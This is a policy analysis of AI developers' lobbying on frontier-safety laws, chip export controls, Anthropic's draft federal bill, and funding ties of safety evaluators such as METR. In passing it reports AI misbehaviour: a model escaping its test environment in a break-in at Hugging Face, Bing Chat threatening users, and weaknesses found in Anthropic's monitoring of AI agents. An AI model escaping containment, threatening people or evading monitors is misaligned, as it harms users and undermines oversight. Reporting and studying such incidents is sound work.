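Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 only with changes. It wanted the state to punish companies for disasters they caused, with very little enforcement before any harm, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. In August the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted much of this. He dropped the agency and limited penalties before a disaster, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop an imminent danger. Other critics had asked for some of the same changes, but Wiener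 named Anthropic when he announced them, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a single developer changing a bill. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the changes, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make rules that affect national security. In his veto letter, Newsom instead argued that the bill could create a false sense of security because it covered only the most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. The companies got the result they wanted, but the letter is weak evidence that their arguments persuaded him.

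SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less of developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Before the final vote, lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal testing agreements or the European code, and it compared the stakes to the space race. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, since the law lets California accept a federal standard in place of the state's own rules on incident reporting.

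New York's RAISE Act changed more between passage and signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors opposed it. The super PAC Leading the Future claimed that laws like it would give China a chance to win the race for AI leadership.

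Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. They removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an oversight office. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The amended act suited any company that already had to comply with California's law, whether or not that company had asked for the changes.

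### The attempt to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government on testing. It warned that DeepSeek's success showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and complained of 781 state bills. Google also asked for preemption. Anthropic focused its submission on testing, security and export controls.

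The House of Representatives soon voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Much of the industry wanted the ban, and the ban's supporters repeatedly invoked China. Amodei publicly opposed it, as did many state attorneys general and several Republican governors. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An attempt to put preemption into that year's defence bill also failed.

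The White House then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court. Under the same order, states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The change helped the companies that disliked the old law, but Colorado politicians had been trying to rewrite it since 2024.

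The administration also intervened in Republican-led Utah, where HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. In February 2026 the White House sent the leader of the Utah Senate a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No developer is known to have asked for the letter. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, won a seat in the state Senate with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote against a sitting senator, and plans to reintroduce the proposal.

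The industry's public case for preemption relies more on cost than on competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which CCIA assumes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues more modestly in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. That is plausible for laws on age checks or labelling, but SB 53 and RAISE put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

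### Chip exports

Developers disagree most openly over chips, and both sides appeal to the race with China. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China to protect the American lead. Nvidia replies that shutting it out of China would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* considers this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Each policy would also help the company that recommends it, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need chips and Nvidia would like to sell chips to them.

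In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Nvidia criticized the rule, while Anthropic supported it and warned of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps. Nvidia dismissed that claim as a tall tale. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Nvidia won twice more that year. It led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, and Amazon and Microsoft, two large buyers of the chips, had supported it. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Nvidia reported spending about that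 much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks's figure probably included money spent on other subjects. In December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia had lobbied for this permission but gained little from it.

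Nvidia's position in Washington then collapsed. In autumn 2026 newspapers reported on Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. US officials believed she worked for Chinese intelligence, but Huang says he never thought so. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also formally abolished Biden's Diffusion Rule, as Nvidia had earlier requested.

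Congress is close to going further. By early December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to add three measures to the defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation beyond the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands.

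Anthropic and OpenAI both support all three bills, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The companies on the losing side still got a concession in the Match Act. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing some machines in China, but they may now ask Washington for permission. The bills have been in the works for months, and the scandal explains their sudden progress better than Anthropic's lobbying does.

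### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published details of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. The draft would put the framework Anthropic published in June into legal language. That framework applied to developers of very large models with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The bill's main requirements, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), are that developers test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

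Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July with similar duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte also promised his bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Six weeks after the leak, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei asked for more than either bill would require.

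| | Anthropic's draft (October) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Amodei's essay (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Stronger emergency shutdown power than in Anthropic's draft | Government may block training or use if safeguards do not keep up with capabilities |
| Evaluators | Registered with the Commerce Department, paid by developers | Licensed private organisations | Public agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside companies |
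| New rules from regulators | Almost none | Extensive | An agency could extend the 60-to-90-day wait |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Bars new state duties in the same three areas | States may go further in most areas |

#### The trigger and the court order

The draft would let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today reports that much of this wording comes from California's laws, including SB 53.

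California uses the numbers to help define the risks that a company must plan for and write about, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine whether the government may act at all. Suppose officials had good evidence that a model was about to cause $300 million in damage and kill ten people. The developer would have had to prepare for larger disasters, but nobody could use the power in Anthropic's draft to stop this smaller one. A danger large enough to meet the thresholds is also much easier to describe in a safety plan than to prove to a judge in advance.

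The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose comments thezvi reproduces, found this bar absurdly high. By his reading, officials would have to explain in detail why no other measure could prevent the disaster, and the court would not have to defer to their judgement. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a shutdown would do to the developer, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

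Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers, but thought a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

His comparison with workplace safety is partly an argument against the draft. American labour officials can ask a judge to stop an imminent danger at a workplace without showing that it threatens 50 people, and the judge can issue an order of up to five days without first hearing from the employer. A similar temporary order for AI would still require a judge's approval while giving officials time to investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to shut a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could be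 irreversible.

Anthropic had unusual reasons to fear officials with wide discretion. The government had banned its products in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might limit these powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. Requiring a court order would also protect Anthropic's rivals from a vindictive official, so it has a public benefit.

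It is unclear whether the draft would prevent another suspension like the one in June, which officials imposed using export controls. Business Today reports that the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could move to halt a model. But Cimino wrote that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. The final wording on this point may matter more to Anthropic than the thresholds do.

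#### Evaluators paid by developers

Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and their models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the results.

That condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next year. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Bullock expects evaluators to compete in the same way, by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price, unless the government licenses them, but the draft only requires them to register.

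The weakness is serious because, under the draft, the government would get much of its information from these evaluators. A lenient evaluator would report no imminent danger, and the Commerce Department would then have little to show a judge. Cimino said that Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". One solution would be for a public body to assign evaluators and collect their fees from developers. Bullock also credited the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act by making clear that evaluators work continuously and by giving them better access to information.

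#### Preemption

Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that the October draft was weaker than that framework. He also found it weaker than existing state laws in places, for example on how quickly companies must report incidents and which risks they must cover.

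Calvin objected most strongly to a clause that, as he read it, would stop states from suspending a model even to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe. Eight states have already sued OpenAI in state court, asking a judge to forbid further tests of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the clause correctly, it would have prevented states from suspending models while leaving a narrow federal way to do so.

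Cimino called the draft a basis for discussion and promised to make clear that states could still regulate evaluators and a company's ability to shut a model down. He also pointed out that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limits what the states or the federal government can regulate. That was a real constraint in a Republican Congress, but Mowshowitz thought it was a poor reason to offer such terms in October, when a Democratic victory in the midterms was likely and the summer's accidents had strengthened the case for strict rules. He suspected Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

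The accidents had changed the text somewhat. Cimino noted that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release, and that developers would have to report a model that escaped its test environment and reached outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report its break-in at Hugging Face, though the break-in probably would not have led to a shutdown.

#### Critics from industry

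Industry objected less to the draft's details than to any federal system for approving models. In August, according to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks had described the idea as a version of what Amodei "has always wanted", an AI equivalent of the agency that approves new drugs. Freedom Bunker also reports that after the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch. The court order in the October draft addresses that worry. Safety advocates attacked the draft for making the switch too hard to use, so a bill that satisfied them would worry Le Pogam more.

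### From the November essay to Congress

On 30 November Amodei asked for regulators to have the power to block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). They could act before a disaster was imminent. He also wanted mandatory testing by public agencies or licensed private testers, which addresses Bullock's complaint. On state laws, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage thezvi quotes.

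Anthropic may have changed its position because of the backlash in October, or because the midterms made stricter rules more likely. Or it may have planned to ask for more all along, since Cimino had said that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet ready to become legislation. Cimino promised a revised draft. If its wording matches the essay, it would be far better evidence of what Anthropic wants than the essay alone, because a bill commits a company to much more.

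Amodei cites the race with China to support these rules, repeating his case for chip controls, whereas Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter regulation. Hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they did not propose a bill.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety since then. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly. Progress had been slow before that too. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

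Lawmakers have mostly been rewriting older bills. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought that draft too weak against the dangers of advanced AI. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stronger version that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one and would add audits of how companies use AI to build better AI. Amodei's essay came out 11 days later, so it could not have prompted the change. Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's outline by 1 December.

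Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the government a faster way to shut down AI systems than either Anthropic's draft or a court could. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting other officials, and companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured tests.

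Lieu wants a vote before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hopes to pass an AI bill from the summer by then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats have little reason to help him because they will control both chambers in January and could then write a stricter law, although Trump could veto it.

### Requests granted and refused

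| Request | Who asked | Race argument | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Not prominent | Partly granted; separate duties apply |
| EU: self-regulation for such models | Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Yes, about European industry | Refused, with concessions for open-weight models |
| SB 1047: less enforcement before harm | Anthropic and others | Not prominent | Granted, then the governor vetoed the bill |
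| SB 1047: no law | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Yes, by some opponents | Granted |
| SB 53: pass the bill | Anthropic | Not prominent | Granted, without outside audits |
| SB 53: accept federal or European compliance | OpenAI | Yes | Partly granted |
| RAISE: weaken or stop the bill | Trade groups, investors | Yes | Partly granted |
| Federal preemption | OpenAI, Google and others | Yes | Refused by Congress; partly pursued by the White House |
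| Looser chip controls | Nvidia | Yes, about Huawei | Granted in 2025, now largely reversed |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic, later OpenAI | Yes | Partly granted; three bills close to passing |
| Federal safety law, in the October or November version | Anthropic | Yes, in November | Not granted so far |

The enacted laws give little support to the theory that developers use safety rules to keep rivals out. If the theory were right, the laws would impose expensive duties on small companies, but California and New York exempt them from the main requirements, and neither state requires outside audits. The European Act requires paperwork from smaller developers too, but its most expensive duties apply only to the largest models. A better test would come if Congress required audits and then lowered the size thresholds.

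The evidence better fits the other account of capture, in which companies avoid binding rules. SB 1047 was vetoed, RAISE lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and SB 53 lost its audits. A $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. But this account does not explain why Congress refused preemption, since companies and their allies used the race argument most heavily when asking for it. It also fits Europe poorly, because the European Commission can withdraw a model from the market.

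Companies did better with governors and presidents than with legislatures. Legislators passed SB 1047, which a governor vetoed, and the RAISE Act, which another governor weakened. The Senate rejected preemption, and Trump then pursued it by executive order. In Europe, three national governments proposed self-regulation and the Parliament resisted it. One exception is that Congress removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, though the White House helped there too. One official may be easier to persuade than a majority of legislators. But governors and presidents also take more of the blame if an industry leaves or the economy slows, so the pattern does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

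Anthropic's record only partly matches what you would expect from a company that mainly fears the risk. It backed SB 53, opposed the ban on state laws and now asks for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's own models. But in its 2024 comments on SB 1047 and in the bill it wrote in 2026, it tried to limit what officials could do before a disaster was close.

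## Who funds, staffs and informs safety advocacy

People usually decide which dangers a bill should address before anyone drafts it. Advocacy groups, researchers and testers do much of the deciding, and many of them depend on frontier developers or their shareholders for money, jobs or access to models. Developers could use that dependence to set the agenda, or they and the advocates may have the same worries. Relations would be friendly in either case, so it matters more who pays whom and on what terms.

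### Where the money comes from

Nobody has published a reliable total for what safety advocates receive, so nobody can say what share of it is publicly known. American private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns, but the charities that receive the money can usually keep their donors' names private. Some funders voluntarily disclose more. Coefficient Giving has a public database of grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make, publishes its recommendations. Many recipients do research as well as advocacy and rarely separate the two in their accounts.

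| Source of money | Financial tie to a developer | Recipient and amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its main donors gave a stake in Anthropic to a non-profit | $3.7m in two grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |
| SFF | Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic | METR, which gives no figure |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to set it up | More than $5m to 11 grantees |
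| The Audacious Project | Pools money from many donors | About $17m to METR |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | None known | Cryptocurrency worth about $665m on paper to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 |
| MacArthur Foundation | None known | $2m to the AI Now Institute |

The Tarbell figure comes from Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the AI Safety Fund figure from Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the AI Now figure from Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round*. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR describes the grant it received alongside the research institute RAND.

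Coefficient Giving's main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Forbes reported that the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025, and later put the holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. That would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Protos quotes Moskovitz as saying the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit.

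This removes the private profit motive but leaves the foundation with a financial interest. If its stake were worth $7.7 billion, a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would leave the foundation with about $770 million less to give away. The foundation therefore has a reason to avoid harming Anthropic, whether or not anyone acts on it.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a similar interest. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement, which named Moskovitz among the other investors. Erick Erickson's Townhall column wrongly says Moskovitz led the round. It also says, without a source, that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy.

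Developers also pay for safety work directly. The AI Safety Fund gave Apollo Research, which tests developers' models, a grant to build tools for detecting AI agents that scheme against their users. The fund has several backers, so no single company could easily threaten to withdraw the grant. But all of the developers behind the fund would benefit if testers avoided embarrassing them. Executives give as individuals too, and Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First.

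### People who change sides, or never had to

In early 2026 David Sacks accused President Biden's AI staff of going to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, according to *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group. Some of them did join Anthropic in 2025, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council.

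But developers hire from both parties. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in June 2026. People also move from developers to governments. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the American institute.

Universities are losing critics as well. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas recently left academic jobs for Anthropic's research institute and Google DeepMind, and two philosophers went to DeepMind. American professors of philosophy, political science and economics typically earn $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim compares this to the revolving door between regulators and industry, where a person's incentives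 may shift too subtly for anyone to notice. Access is another attraction. Ball thinks decisions inside the companies will matter more than most people realise.

Philanthropic money also puts people into government. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Open Philanthropy as a major funder, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. A foundation that funds fellows does not necessarily tell them what to advise, but it helps decide which kinds of expert a congressional office can get for free.

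Some ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Coefficient Giving still acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

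Disclosure lets outsiders discount a funder's judgement but does not make it impartial. People who have worked and lived together for a decade can agree about AI without being told to, and they may also overlook the same things.

### METR's independence

METR became the main test case for these suspicions in September 2026, when Amodei gave it as an example of an organisation that should place staff inside Anthropic. METR began as a team at Christiano's research centre. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

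#### The money

Two days after Amodei's essay, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) argued that Anthropic shares support Good Ventures, which in turn supports the organisations behind METR, so METR could not risk hurting the share price. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". Protos reported the claim without checking it.

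METR's own account of its funding offers little support for this claim. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on its published list of supporters. The list includes Britain's AI Security Institute, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The Packard and Pew fortunes came from computers and oil, respectively, long before Anthropic existed.

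METR has links to Anthropic's investors, though not the ones Bass stressed. It has received money on SFF's recommendation, and SFF's main donor is Tallinn. Another supporter, Schmidt Sciences, was founded by Eric Schmidt, who also invested in Anthropic in 2021. The list gives no amounts and includes pooled funds with many donors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its confidentiality rules cover some funding information. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of the $71 million METR raised in the six months to August 2026 came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

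METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier developer. Barnes's earlier appeal for money in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR still accepts a large amount of free access to developers' models, which it needs for its tests.

The recent growth in donations should also help, because an organisation with more money can more easily afford to lose one donor, unless that donor supplied most of it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three areas of work, so $71 million was far more than METR had planned for.

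#### Access and friendships

A better criticism of METR concerns its staff's social ties and its lack of power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

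METR replies in part that it needs people who understand frontier research. Barnes said that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to compete with those developers for staff. This is a good reason to hire from the same community, but doing so also means that METR's employees could later want jobs at the companies they assess. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

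AI developers now give outside evaluators much better access. In 2024 the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that METR did not work as closely with developers as many people assumed. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, but each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

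Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms in October that give METR much more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.

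Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. This restriction may be justified, because a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But it leaves Anthropic in control of what the public learns about one of the most serious risks.

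#### What METR has published

METR's reports are the best evidence on whether these ties have made it less critical. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the tests. METR's *Updates* also records that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR helped run a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a similar result.

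METR is evidently willing to publish findings that Anthropic would rather not have to explain. It has not yet had to tell the public that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model, which would be a much harder test. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, it published seven assessments of Anthropic and three of OpenAI, and it also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic may simply have offered more access, but METR's work depends so heavily on Anthropic that it would lose a lot if the company ended the arrangement.

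Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it for money or operations. METR holds no shares and takes no fee, but it could not do this work without Anthropic's models. Accenture fits the standard worse because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

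### Which risks outsiders can study

Developers decide who may examine their models and usage records, so they influence which dangers researchers can document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for strong evidence will neglect risks that companies have not disclosed or that are hard to measure. It cites Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023, as an example of selective disclosure. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn how the company's technical choices had led to the behaviour.

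A rule that requires proof before action will favour action on a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, because researchers can easily check for them. The subtler associations that remain after a developer trains those statements away are harder to find, and the effects of millions of people using the model are harder still to measure.

Industry also supplies many of the researchers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also examined a 2024 article that called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice-president and several start-up founders, had undisclosed ties to companies. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

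Casper and colleagues compare such calls for more evidence to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison fits people who oppose AI rules because the danger is unproven. It fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because their leaders signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. In either case, Casper and colleagues propose a useful remedy. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report risks, because waiting for evidence before requiring disclosure makes the evidence harder to get.

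In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities had published since January 2020. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

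Several of those subjects could lead to lawsuits or require a company to change a product that already earns money. That might explain the gap, but so might the fact that developers employ mostly engineers, not doctors or lawyers. The study also counts only published papers, and a company may study addiction privately. The pattern is consistent with the worry about agenda-setting but doesn't prove that companies intended it.

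Limited access hinders research on some subjects more than others. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, criticise safety researchers for concentrating on misuse and existential risk and neglecting people's livelihoods. They cite a study that linked the arrival of ChatGPT to a 21 per cent fall in advertisements for online writing and coding jobs. The advertisements were public, so researchers could measure this without a developer's help. They would need that help to find out whether a model had tried to escape from a test, because only the developer has the records.

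Outsiders must rely on developers' word more for catastrophic risks than for other risks. This makes it easy for developers to exaggerate catastrophic risks, as critics of "doom" suspect they do, and equally easy to play them down.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Many critics of the safety agenda claim that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised AI's benefits. They then said how worried they were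 about various risks.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that readers who learn to fear one danger stop caring about the other.

However, reading a few headlines in one sitting cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. People can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can act on both, because a committee has a limited number of hearings. A testing institute must likewise divide its staff and budget between subjects. These institutions might therefore be distracted even if voters' concerns stay the same.

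The record of governments is mixed. In 2025 ministers dropped bias from the work of Britain's institute as they turned to security, not because they had become more afraid of extinction. The same year, the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it has passed no law on frontier safety. Congress, at least, has so far done more about a present harm than about extinction. A proper test would compare how committees and agencies spent their time before and after extinction warnings became prominent.

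### Shared outlook or direction by funders

Several groups funded by Anthropic's investors have acted against Anthropic's interests, which suggests that the investors don't control them. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Such a ban would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work. In its 2025 safety index, the institute gave Anthropic only a C+, though this was the highest overall grade, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose SFF's grants, attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak.

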